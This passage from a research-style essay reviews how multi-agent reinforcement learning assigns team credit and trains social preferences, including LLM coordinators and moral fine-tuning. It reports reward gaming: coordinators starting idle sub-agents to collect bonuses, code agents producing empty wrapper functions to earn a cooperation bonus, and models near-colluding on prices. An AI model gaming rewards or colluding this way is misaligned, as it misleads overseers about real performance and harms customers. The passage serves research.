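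An agent rewarded with its own payoff learns much more easily. In the group of 1,000, keeping its unit raises its payoff by 0.998, while the random choices of the other 999 typically shift that payoff by only about 0.025, so trying each action once is enough for it to learn to free-ride. Rewarding agents with the group's average instead of its total doesn't make learning easier, because it shrinks the effect of an agent's own action and the noise from the others' choices by the same factor.

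The calculation assumes that the other agents act independently. The noise can grow faster if they all react to the same events, but it shrinks as they settle on a policy and explore less.

The same problem appears in experiments. Many training algorithms use policy gradients, which estimate from sampled rounds how a small change to the network would affect the reward. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the variance of this estimate in a game where agents share a cost for overloading resources. It rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. They also trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers. With 2 agents, the standard method MAPPO did about as well as their own. With 10 agents, MAPPO scored −29.4 and theirs scored −9.7 (closer to zero is better), although MAPPO trained for 2.5 times as many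 episodes.

Some tasks are harder still because they reward only complete success. If a team is rewarded only when every agent picks the right one of two actions, ten agents choosing at random succeed on average once in 1,024 rounds. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game with two actions per agent, in which the chance that a training step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

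### Lazy agents

A team reward also goes to agents that do nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the typical case as one agent being active while the other is idle.

A lazy agent would earn more if it did useful work, but it has never learned how. Unlike a free-rider, it gains nothing by being idle. Suppose one of two cooks has learned to make soup and delivers four bowls per game, while the other still moves almost at random. When the beginner tries to help, it gets in the way and the team delivers three. This lowers the beginner's reward, so training makes it more likely to stand still, even if two skilled cooks could deliver seven.

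Sunehag and colleagues trace the problem to agents seeing only part of their world. An agent that can't see its partner working may receive rewards unrelated to its own actions, and training will reinforce whatever it happened to be doing.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

One remedy is to subtract the part of the total that an agent didn't affect. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, used what researchers now call a difference reward. If G is the group's result, agent i receives

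Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, but with agent i's replaced by a default).

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in its action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. The agent's interest still matches the group's, but most of the noise from other agents cancels out. In the public goods game, with keeping as the default, an agent receives 0.6 for contributing and 0 for keeping, whatever the others do. Trying each action for one round is then enough to learn which is better, even among 1,000 agents.

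Wolpert and colleagues tested this on 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night was most valuable to the group when six agents came, and worth almost nothing when it was badly overcrowded. The researchers compared three rewards: an equal share of the value of the night the agent chose, the value of the whole week, and the difference reward.

With equal shares, agents kept crowding the bar and the group's results got worse over time. The group's total and the difference reward both led to the best possible outcome, but learning from the total was slower. When only one night counted, agents rewarded with the total needed 1,250 weeks, five times as long as with the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. By week 2,000 of a typical run with the difference reward, six agents attended on each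 of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. This arrangement gives the highest total, even though most agents attend on a badly overcrowded night.

The difference reward also required less information. Each agent needed only the attendance on its own night, while computing the group's total required the attendance on all seven. This can matter a lot in computer networks, where, as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out, a team reward means giving every router the throughput of the entire network at every step.

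The main difficulty is working out what would have happened without the agent's action. A designer needs either the formula for the group's result or a simulator that can replay events. This is easy in the bar experiment, since removing one visitor changes only one night's attendance. It is much harder if an action changes what others do for months afterwards. Yang and Liu also argue that difference rewards still carry noise that grows with the size of the group. In the bar experiment, larger groups hardly affected the difference reward, so the remaining noise probably depends on how strongly the agents' actions interact.

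Their own remedy uses knowledge of what a good overall result looks like. For example, engineers can calculate how evenly a set of servers should share its load. The algorithm compares the actual loads with this target and gives each agent a signal based only on the servers it affects. With 1,500 agents, training came close to its final performance in fewer than 10 episodes on average. The method works only if moving towards the target reliably improves the group's result, and few social problems have such a target.

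### Learning each agent's share

Value decomposition avoids calculating what would have happened without an agent. Instead, the algorithm learns how to divide the credit. Sunehag and colleagues gave each agent a network that estimates the value of its own actions from its own observations. The estimate for the whole team is the sum:

Q(team) = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

where oᵢ is what agent i observes and aᵢ is its action. Training corrects this sum in the same way as a deep Q-network corrects its estimate, but it uses the team's reward and adjusts all the agents' networks at once. Suppose a team earns 5 when agents A and B both work, 3 when only A works, 2 when only B works and 0 when neither does. Over many rounds, A's network learns to value working 3 points above resting, and B's learns a gap of 2. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes the process as assigning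 credit according to how well an agent's situation and action predict the team's result.

Once training ends, each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate. The team's estimate is the sum of the agents' estimates, so these separate choices also maximise the team's estimate. In tests by Sunehag and colleagues, the method did better than training on the undivided team reward.

But a sum can't represent every task. In the table-lifting example, no separate values for the two robots add up to 10 when both lift, −10 when only one lifts and 0 when neither does. A later method, QMIX, uses a more flexible formula, but the team's estimate must still rise whenever any one agent's estimate rises. In the table example, lifting should raise the team's estimate only if the other robot lifts too, so QMIX can't represent this task exactly either.

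Designers can also keep individual rewards and, when evaluating an agent's action, count other agents' rewards only if the action could affect them. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, map which agents can affect each other and how quickly. If a robot's action can't reach a distant robot for ten steps, the algorithm leaves out whatever the distant robot earns in those steps. This removes noise without ignoring later effects on others. When every agent immediately affects every other, the method becomes an ordinary team reward. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) similarly drops the parts of the group's reward that an agent doesn't influence.

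### Sharing less than everything

A simpler option is to mix the agent's own reward with the team's. OpenAI Five, a group of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned this way. OpenAI called the mixing weight τ "team spirit":

reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × the team's average reward.

Training began with a low τ and raised it towards 1, so agents got clear feedback about their own basic skills early on. Once they could play, their reward depended on the team.

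A mixture can also work better than full sharing when the weights stay fixed. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) studied this in a game called Cleanup. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. There were six agents in three pairs, and each agent's reward was a weighted mix of its own points, its pair's average and the average of all six. The table shows the average reward per agent in each episode.

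| Weight on own points | Weight on the pair | Weight on all six | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |

Agents rewarded only for their own points did worst. Adding a little self-interest to a reward shared by everyone gave the best result, 33 per cent above full sharing. Sharing mainly within pairs earned 30 per cent more than full sharing.

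A better division of labour explains the difference. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples, collecting just over 700 each. With a weight of 0.2 on their own points, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 each. Full sharing also gave cleaners a reason to switch to picking, since more pickers would have raised everyone's reward. They didn't learn to switch, probably because they were already earning a steady reward and one agent's attempts at picking barely changed it.

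Under full sharing, an apple is worth 0.17 to every agent, whoever picks it. With the 0.2 and 0.8 weights, it is worth 0.33 to the agent that picks it and 0.13 to each of the others. Picking therefore gives an agent a much stronger signal, while cleaners still earn enough from other agents' apples to keep cleaning. Pairs have a similar advantage, because an agent that cleans for one partner can more easily learn that its work earns reward. When the weight on the pair fell to 0.6, only one pair fully divided the work, and one agent in another pair began to rely on other agents' cleaning.

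Team size matters for the same reason. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes two opposite effects of adding teammates. A teammate makes it more likely that useful preparation, such as cleaning, coincides with a reward. But as the team grows, its average reward varies less with what any one member does, until it carries almost no information about that member. In a simple game where agents had to visit one place before collecting a reward at another, a lone agent earned 25 per cent of the best possible reward. A team of two earned 67 per cent, and larger teams did less well.

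In Cleanup, the same researchers found that teams of two or four did best, while in a team of six, two agents wasted effort cleaning the same stretch of river. This comparison is less clear because a larger team also meant more agents competing for the same apples. *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* (Radke, 2023) avoids this problem by keeping the population at six. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one team of six.

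Full sharing is not always worse, though. Radke, Larson and Brecht also had 25 agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners, and full sharing led every agent to cooperate with everyone. That game requires only one choice and no division of labour, so the agents had much less to work out.

Splitting up a large group can help even without any training. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), ten teams of ten AI agents beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks tested. Noisy rewards played no part in that result, and the ten teams also had an advantage because only the best of their ten results counted.

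### Team rewards for language models

Developers can train language models on a team reward in much the same way. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called MAGRPO. The agents attempt a task several times, and a single score rates each joint attempt. The algorithm subtracts the average score of all the attempts:

advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score.

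If four attempts score 2, 4, 6 and 8, subtracting their average of 5 gives advantages of −3, −1, +1 and +3. Training then makes each agent's responses in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Subtracting the average corrects for the difficulty of the task, but it doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's. If one agent writes an excellent paragraph and its partner ruins the article, training makes both agents' responses less likely.

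In one experiment, two small models wrote a Python function together. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function, and neither could see the other's work. The reward was based on correct structure and syntax and on passing tests, with a bonus if the main function made proper use of the helper. On a standard set of problems, the pair's code passed 43 per cent of tests before training and 62 per cent after. Code from a single model of about the same total size, without extra training, passed 65 per cent. On problems chosen because they divide naturally into parts, the trained pair's code passed 71 per cent and the single model's passed 63 per cent.

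Some of the standard problems are too simple to divide, and training on them with a cooperation bonus pushed the agents towards empty cooperation, such as a main function that merely wraps the helper. Liu and colleagues also trained pairs of agents to write summaries, and the pairs' scores rose from 23 to 95 per cent of the maximum. That rise is weaker evidence of quality, since the reward measured length, overlap in vocabulary and the number of transition words. These experiments also used only two agents, so the credit assignment problem was at its mildest.

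Researchers have tried many other rewards for teams of language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) sorts them into eight families. Of the 51 works that Zhang could assign to a family, 15 used a hybrid of several rewards, 10 used a purely shared reward, and 7 rewarded orchestration, meaning how well a coordinating agent divides up work and combines the results. Only one method estimated the contribution of a single message by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it, as a difference reward does for an action.

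The best-documented commercial example is Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 can divide a task among up to 100 sub-agents, and K2.6 among up to 300. Moonshot's training method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), trains only the coordinating agent and keeps the sub-agents frozen. This avoids much of the credit assignment problem, because the algorithm doesn't have to divide credit among the sub-agents. But it also means the sub-agents don't learn to work together any better.

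Coordinators can also exploit rewards for orchestration. A coordinator may do everything itself, so Moonshot gives it a bonus for starting sub-agents. But it can collect that bonus by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot also rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot reduces both bonuses to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the final result counts.

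### High reward without cooperation

A rising team reward doesn't show that agents have learned to work together. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to play three games on a grid. The models picked from a menu of short actions, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and ordinary software carried them out. Mao and Perrault used a version of MAGRPO for training and gave all agents the same team reward. Each agent had its own small set of trainable weights on top of a shared model.

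In a seven-agent version of Cleanup, the team went from collecting no apples to collecting about 93 per episode. Three agents became pickers, three became cleaners and one hardly moved, without being assigned roles. When all seven shared one set of trainable weights, they collected almost nothing, because they all learned the same behaviour and none did the other half of the work. A shared reward therefore wasn't enough to produce a division of labour, because the agents also had to be able to learn different behaviours.

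In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples from six patches, and a patch dies if they eat its last apple. Before training, the agents destroyed all six patches by about halfway through the game. After training, about 2.5 patches survived to the end, because roughly two agents harvested while the rest waited. The group's total rose from 77 to 98 apples. Mao and Perrault call the reward nearly flat, which understates a 28 per cent increase, but the reward alone does not show how much more sustainable the harvesting became.

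Overcooked gave the opposite result. Two agents cook and deliver onion soup, and in one kitchen each has everything needed to work alone. The trained pair delivered 6.8 soups per game, up from 0.2 before training, but never passed each other an item. One agent mostly chose to load onions and also handled the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72 per cent of the time. Mao and Perrault describe them as one worker and one idler. Calling the second agent an idler may be slightly unfair, since the agents delivered four and two soups when each played alone, a total close to the pair's 6.8.

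In a second kitchen, one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and serving window. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups there, and each agent alone delivered none. The researchers checked the exact roles in only one training run, but the contrast between the kitchens suggests that the agents learned to cooperate when the task required it. The first pair is good enough for a designer who only wants more soup, but the first kitchen is poor training for agents that will later face work neither can do alone. Designers can detect this problem by testing each agent without its partner, but not by looking at the team's score.

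## How much should an agent care about others, and can that be trained?

A team reward counts everyone's payoff as much as the agent's own. Designers can also choose something between that and pure self-interest by giving an agent a social preference, a term in its reward that depends on what others receive. The mixtures of own and team reward that worked well in Dota 2 and Cleanup are simple examples. Economists and psychologists devised other social preferences to explain why people share money with strangers, and researchers have since built several of them into artificial agents.

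### Adding up others' payoffs or averaging them

The most basic social preference is a weighted sum:

reward = own payoff + w × the sum of the others' payoffs.

An agent with w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = 1 receives the full team reward. At w = 0.5, an agent will give up 1 point if others gain more than 2 points in total. Some designers use the average of the others' payoffs instead of the sum. The two are identical with one partner but diverge quickly as the group grows.

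In a public goods game with n players and a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed unit returns 1.6 ÷ n to every player. The contributor therefore loses 1 − 1.6 ÷ n, and each of the n − 1 others gains 1.6 ÷ n. The agent contributes if w, the weight it places on others' gains, is greater than its own loss divided by the others' total gain.

| Group size | Contributor's loss | Others' total gain | Others' average gain | Weight needed on the sum | Weight needed on the average |
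|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.984 | 1.584 | 0.016 | 0.62 | 61.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.9984 | 1.5984 | 0.0016 | 0.62 | 624 |

If the agent weighs the sum of the others' payoffs, the required weight never rises above 0.625, however large the group becomes. If it weighs their average payoff, the required weight grows almost in proportion to the size of the group. An agent that weighs the average payoff of 999 strangers as heavily as its own gives each stranger about a thousandth of the weight it gives itself, so it keeps its unit.

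For large groups, a designer should therefore choose a weight for each other member and sum the weighted terms. If a designer tunes a weight on the average with four agents and then trains 1,000 agents with the same weight, the agents will be almost selfish. This mistake is easy to make because many published formulas use averages and most experiments involve fewer than ten agents.

Adding up payoffs corrects the incentive but leaves the reward noisy, so if the weight is barely above the threshold, it is very hard for an agent to discover that contributing is worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a weight of w = 0.7, a little above the threshold. Contributing then raises an agent's reward by only 0.12. By the same estimate as for team rewards, the agent needs about 24,000 rounds of each action to detect the difference, compared with 2,000 at w = 1.

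### The least sharing that works

In richer worlds, nobody can work out the threshold by hand. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents that exchange part of their rewards. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it receives

s × own reward + (1 − s) ÷ (n − 1) × the sum of the others' rewards.

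The self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward, s, that every agent can keep and still do better by cooperating. In the public goods game with n players, an agent contributes if s is below 1.6 ÷ n. With four players, each can keep up to 40 per cent of its reward and give 20 per cent to each of the others. Another player's reward then counts half as much as one's own, which is the threshold of 0.5 from the table. In a group of 1,000, each agent can keep at most 0.16 per cent. The remaining 99.84 per cent is split among 999 others, so each of them counts only 0.62 times as much as the agent itself.

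Willis and colleagues used versions of Commons Harvest and Cleanup with seven agents. To make the test demanding, they first let the agents become selfish. They started by training one agent, rewarded for its own apples, and added the others one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four still harvested sustainably, but groups of five or more stripped the patches bare. An agent that overharvests gets the whole apple, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, so its share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

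The researchers then lowered s in steps. In Commons Harvest, the group's total was 295 when agents kept 33 per cent of their reward and peaked at 540 when they kept 29 per cent. In Cleanup, the total peaked at 4,613 when they kept 25 per cent. At the best-performing shares, an agent counted every other agent's reward 0.4 times as much as its own in Commons Harvest and 0.5 times as much in Cleanup. Agents can therefore favour themselves by a factor of two or more and still serve the group about as well as with a full team reward.

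These thresholds are approximate. Willis and colleagues ran each setting only five times, and Cleanup agents that kept 29 per cent already reached about 90 per cent of the best total. Agents that had trained alone, and so had never learned to compete, also cooperated at slightly higher values of s, though they took longer to do so.

In one recording of Cleanup from before the agents shared rewards, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when the apples had run out. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and earned its reward entirely from the others' harvests.

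A third environment shows why it is worth measuring whether a social dilemma exists. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give a larger reward that all five agents share. Each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones, although the situation looks like a social dilemma. Sharing rewards did not help. The agents needed to learn about the delayed benefit, and they did when the researchers started with a small group and gradually enlarged it.

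Every agent in these experiments kept the same share of its reward. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), which covers simpler games, also defines a general version in which each player can transfer a different share to each other player. This could matter when some members of a group can do far more harm than others.

### Guilt and envy

A weighted sum takes no account of who is ahead. Inequity aversion, a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, penalises gaps between payoffs:

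Uᵢ = rᵢ − α ÷ (n − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β ÷ (n − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

Here rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, rⱼ is another member's, and each sum runs over all the others. The α term, informally called envy, lowers the agent's reward when others have more than it does. The β term, informally called guilt, lowers it when the agent has more.

In the public goods game, a player that keeps its unit always ends up 1 ahead of every contributor. If everyone else contributes, guilt therefore lowers a free-rider's utility by β. A guilty agent contributes if β is above 0.6 in a group of 4, or above 0.998 in a group of 1,000. The threshold stays below 1 even though the formula uses an average, because the gap between a free-rider and a contributor doesn't shrink as the group grows. But guilt is weaker when fewer of the others contribute. If only half of them do, β has to be twice as large. If none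 of them do, the agent has no guilt to motivate it, and envy discourages it from contributing.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) trained groups of five agents with this reward in Cleanup and Harvest. Harvest poses the same problem as Commons Harvest. In both worlds, an agent could also fire a beam that subtracted 1 point from its own reward and 50 from its target's. Agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards faded.

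Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. A guilty agent can reduce its penalty most quickly by cleaning, which produces apples for others to eat. Envy didn't have this effect, because fining a free-rider doesn't clean the river.

In Harvest, the pattern was reversed. Guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that took too much. The fines wiped out a large part of the group's gains.

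When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, most of the benefit disappeared. An agent that overharvests normally suffers the consequences much later, if at all, and may never learn that overharvesting caused them. Guilt and envy penalize the agent as soon as it acts selfishly, so it doesn't have to learn about distant consequences.

Envy can also make an agent destructive. In a small test game, one of two agents started with half as many apples as the other and could press a button that removed its neighbour's uncollected apples. Selfish agents never pressed it, since they gained nothing from it, but envious agents did. Any agent that prefers equality can close a gap by raising the lower payoff or reducing the higher one, so a designer who wants to help the group has to make sure the agent learns to raise the lower one.

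### Preferring a particular split

Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, describes how a person likes to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle:

θ = arctan(the others' average reward ÷ the agent's own reward).

If only the agent earns anything, θ is 0°. If it earns the same as the others' average, θ is 45°, and if only the others earn, θ is 90°. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward is

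U = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|.

An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, and the researchers call one with a target of 90° altruistic. But the angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so the penalty is the same whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 100. An agent can also move towards 90° by reducing its own reward, even if nobody else gains.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In each episode, five agents drawn at random played together. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target angle. In mixed populations, the angles varied around an average, typically by 6 to 11 degrees. The table shows the group's total reward, with an equality score in brackets that runs from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

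| Target angles | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Stronger concern for others raised total rewards in both worlds, though moderate concern was not enough in Cleanup. The uniform altruists produced a lot but divided it very unequally. They all preferred others to have the rewards, but someone had to pick the apples, so most learned to do the supporting work and a few learned to collect nearly everything. Each agent then kept its role regardless of which agents it played with.

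This rigid specialisation works less well in a mixed population. An agent may be the most generous member of its group in one episode and the least generous in the next, so it benefits from learning both to clean and to pick, and when to do each. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each world. In Cleanup, agents with higher target angles cleaned more and set off for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher target angles more often left the last apple in a patch and stayed further from other agents, which spread the harvesting over several patches.

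The researchers used the median agent's reward to judge how general the agents' skills were, because the median is low if only a few specialists earn anything. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. This evidence is indirect, since a high median doesn't prove that agents can cope with unfamiliar partners.

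It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from diversity. The best mixed populations had an average angle of 75°, and McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations earned only slightly more than the uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and both earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among mixed populations with high average angles, a wider spread of angles went with a somewhat higher median reward in HarvestPatch, but the researchers found no clear effect in Cleanup. Part of the advantage may therefore come from agents giving a lot of weight to others' rewards and some to their own, rather than from diversity.

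### Combining altruism and fairness

A weighted sum can leave one agent with all the work, and a dislike of inequality can leave everyone equally badly off. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two in one formula, which for two agents is

reward = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ).

In this formula, α is the weight on the agent's own results and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, so with equal weights, results of 8 and 0 count as 4, the same as results of 4 and 4. At ρ = 0.5, the equal split still counts as 4, but the unequal one counts as only 2. The lower ρ is, the more the worse-off agent's result matters.

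Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where attempts to clean failed half the time. Each agent weighted its own results at 0.3 and its partner's at 0.7, with ρ = 0.2. Both agents learned to clean in 9 of 10 training runs. With a team reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run, and the pair earned 42 per cent less. Pairs with inequity aversion shared the cleaning in only 2 of 10 runs.

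Putting more weight on the partner in the formula increased total cleaning, though an extreme weight made the pair very unequal again. Lowering ρ hardly changed the amount of cleaning but divided it more evenly. In Harvest, fairness was of little use because even selfish agents earned almost equal amounts while they destroyed their shared resource. Giving others' results more weight prevented the destruction.

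The experiments don't show that the method works for large groups. Nearly all used two agents, the main comparison in Harvest used a single training run per method, and the researchers chose the two settings by trying many values. Wei and colleagues also point out that their reward has the same noise problem as a team reward.

### Letting evolution choose the preference

All these methods require someone to pick the weights. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used simulated evolution to find them instead. Each agent had two neural networks. The policy network chose its actions, and a reward network with only two hidden units turned the recent rewards of all five players into a bonus or penalty. The agent learned by trial and error from the sum of its own reward and this bonus or penalty.

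Evolution ran more slowly on top of this learning. The system scored networks over many episodes, copied the successful ones and made small random changes to the copies. When each agent had its own reward network, scored by that agent's earnings, evolution favoured selfish preferences. In Cleanup, these agents did no better than agents without a reward network, which earned about zero.

Wang and colleagues then separated the two selection processes. In each episode, they gave all five players the same reward network, drawn from a separate population. Policy networks still survived according to what their own agent earned, but reward networks survived according to what the whole group earned, a process biologists call group selection. A reward network that led players to ruin their shared resource died out, even if one of them earned a lot.

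Groups with these shared reward networks did about as well as groups with the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. Giving each agent its own reward network also worked when cooperative agents were grouped together, but this requires a reliable way to recognise them. Shared networks worked with random partners.

Evolution also produced different preferences in the two worlds. In Cleanup, the result was close to simple altruism, in which others' rewards are rewarding in themselves. In Harvest, the network's two parts had opposing effects, perhaps because an agent there also has to react when others take too much. A preference copied from one world may therefore work badly in another.

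This method selects preferences by the group's total reward, while each agent learns from a faster and more personal signal. But it needs a simulator that can run very many episodes, and every agent must know exactly what rewards the others receive. The agents in each group also shared one reward network, so the evolved preferences were never tested alongside more selfish ones in the same group.

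### Moral rewards for language models

Developers can give language models social preferences through post-training. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small model this way on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One reward, which was utilitarian, equalled the sum of both players' payoffs. Another, which was rule-based, penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Training on moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games.

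The rule-based reward doesn't require anyone to measure welfare, which helps when an action affects thousands of people in ways that are hard to measure. But it covers only the wrongs its designer thought of.

*MoralReason* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to written moral dilemmas instead of games. When a model was rewarded for reasoning from duties and rules, its score for such reasoning rose from about 0.21 to 0.66 on dilemmas unlike those in its training. Training on utilitarian reasoning also worked, but training on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, had little success.

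Such scores measure a model's arguments about a dilemma, which may not match its actions when it has something to lose. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The agents often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their own payoff. A convincing test of moral training therefore has to include choices where acting morally lowers the agent's payoff.

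### "What if everybody did that?"

An agent can also reach cooperative decisions without adding up anyone else's payoff, by asking what would happen if everybody acted as it does. Psychologists call this universalisation. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained it into a language model using a formula from economics. Leaving out its terms for envy and guilt, the formula is

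utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff, given what others will probably do + κ × own payoff if the others did the same.

In the public goods game, an agent earns 1 if everyone keeps their unit and 1.6 if everyone contributes, so the second part is 0.6 higher when the agent contributes. The first part is lower when the agent contributes, by 0.6 in a group of 4 and by 0.9984 in a group of 1,000. The agent therefore contributes if κ exceeds 0.5 in the group of 4 or 0.62 in the group of 1,000. These thresholds are the same as for a weight on the sum of others' payoffs, so universalisation can also lead agents to contribute in large groups.

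Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Before training, it cooperated 97 per cent of the time when moving first in a Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 30 per cent for people, and different payoffs hardly changed its rate. They calculated the best choices in several economic games, once for a selfish player and once for a player that universalises. They then trained one copy of the model on each set of answers and the reasoning behind them.

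The two copies behaved differently in situations outside their training. When each set prices as one of two competing sellers and the prompt stressed competition, the selfish copy charged the normal competitive price and the moral copy charged less. When the prompt nudged them towards collusion, both raised their prices, but the moral copy raised them less. The original GPT-4o came close to monopoly prices.

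The moral copy's low prices are good for customers, but the formula doesn't predict them. If "everybody" means the two sellers, universalising should push prices up, because each seller earns most when both charge the monopoly price. The model probably learned something broader from its training, such as fairness towards customers. So a developer can't assume that a model has learned the exact preference behind its training examples.

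Designers can put the same question to an agent without training it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested this with language-model agents that share a resource such as a fishery, by adding a sentence to each agent's memory. The sentence stated that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. The essay *why another round of prisoner’s dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* cites the result as evidence that universalisation leads to more sustainable outcomes.

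The sentence raised a moral question, but it also gave the agents the amount they could safely take. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 fish, and the fish that remain double each month, up to 100. Each agent can safely take 10. An agent given this number doesn't have to calculate it, so having the number may explain part of the improvement. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some agents only the number and others only the moral question.

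Universalisation also depends on how an agent describes its own action. In Cleanup, the river would clog up if everybody picked apples, and nobody would pick apples if everybody cleaned. The group needs both actions, but neither passes the test. A rule such as "clean when the river is getting dirty and too few others are cleaning" passes. Agents would therefore need to learn to universalise rules that assign different roles, which is harder than imagining everyone doing the same thing.

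People seem to acquire this kind of reasoning early. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) cites research in which even young children made moral judgments consistent with asking "What if everybody did that?" The psychologist Sydney Levine, who led that research, and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, now plan to measure how reliably AI agents reason about rules and agreements. Reliability is a concern because, in tests of four leading models, merely reordering the considerations changed a model's moral judgment in up to 22 per cent of cases.

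### Can selfish agents exploit caring ones?

An agent that cares about others unconditionally is easy to exploit. In the four-player public goods game, an agent with a weight of 0.6 on the sum of others' payoffs contributes no matter what they do. A selfish agent earns 1 if it joins three free-riders and 2.2 if it joins three of these altruists. A selfish newcomer can therefore gain more as a developer trains more altruists.

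How serious this exploitation is depends on who controls the agents. If one organisation runs all of them and wants the highest total, exploitation within the group does it no harm, because every contribution still raises the total. On an open platform, however, agents work for different people. Users whose agents keep giving up earnings to help other people's agents will probably replace them with more selfish ones. Caring agents could then disappear, just as altruistic preferences did when Wang and colleagues judged each preference by the earnings of the agent that had it.

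Some social preferences partly protect an agent from exploitation. In a group of four, a guilty agent with β = 1 and no envy contributes only if at least two of the others do, so one free-rider can exploit it but two can't. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group shared it. Envious agents protect themselves better, but they use expensive fines.

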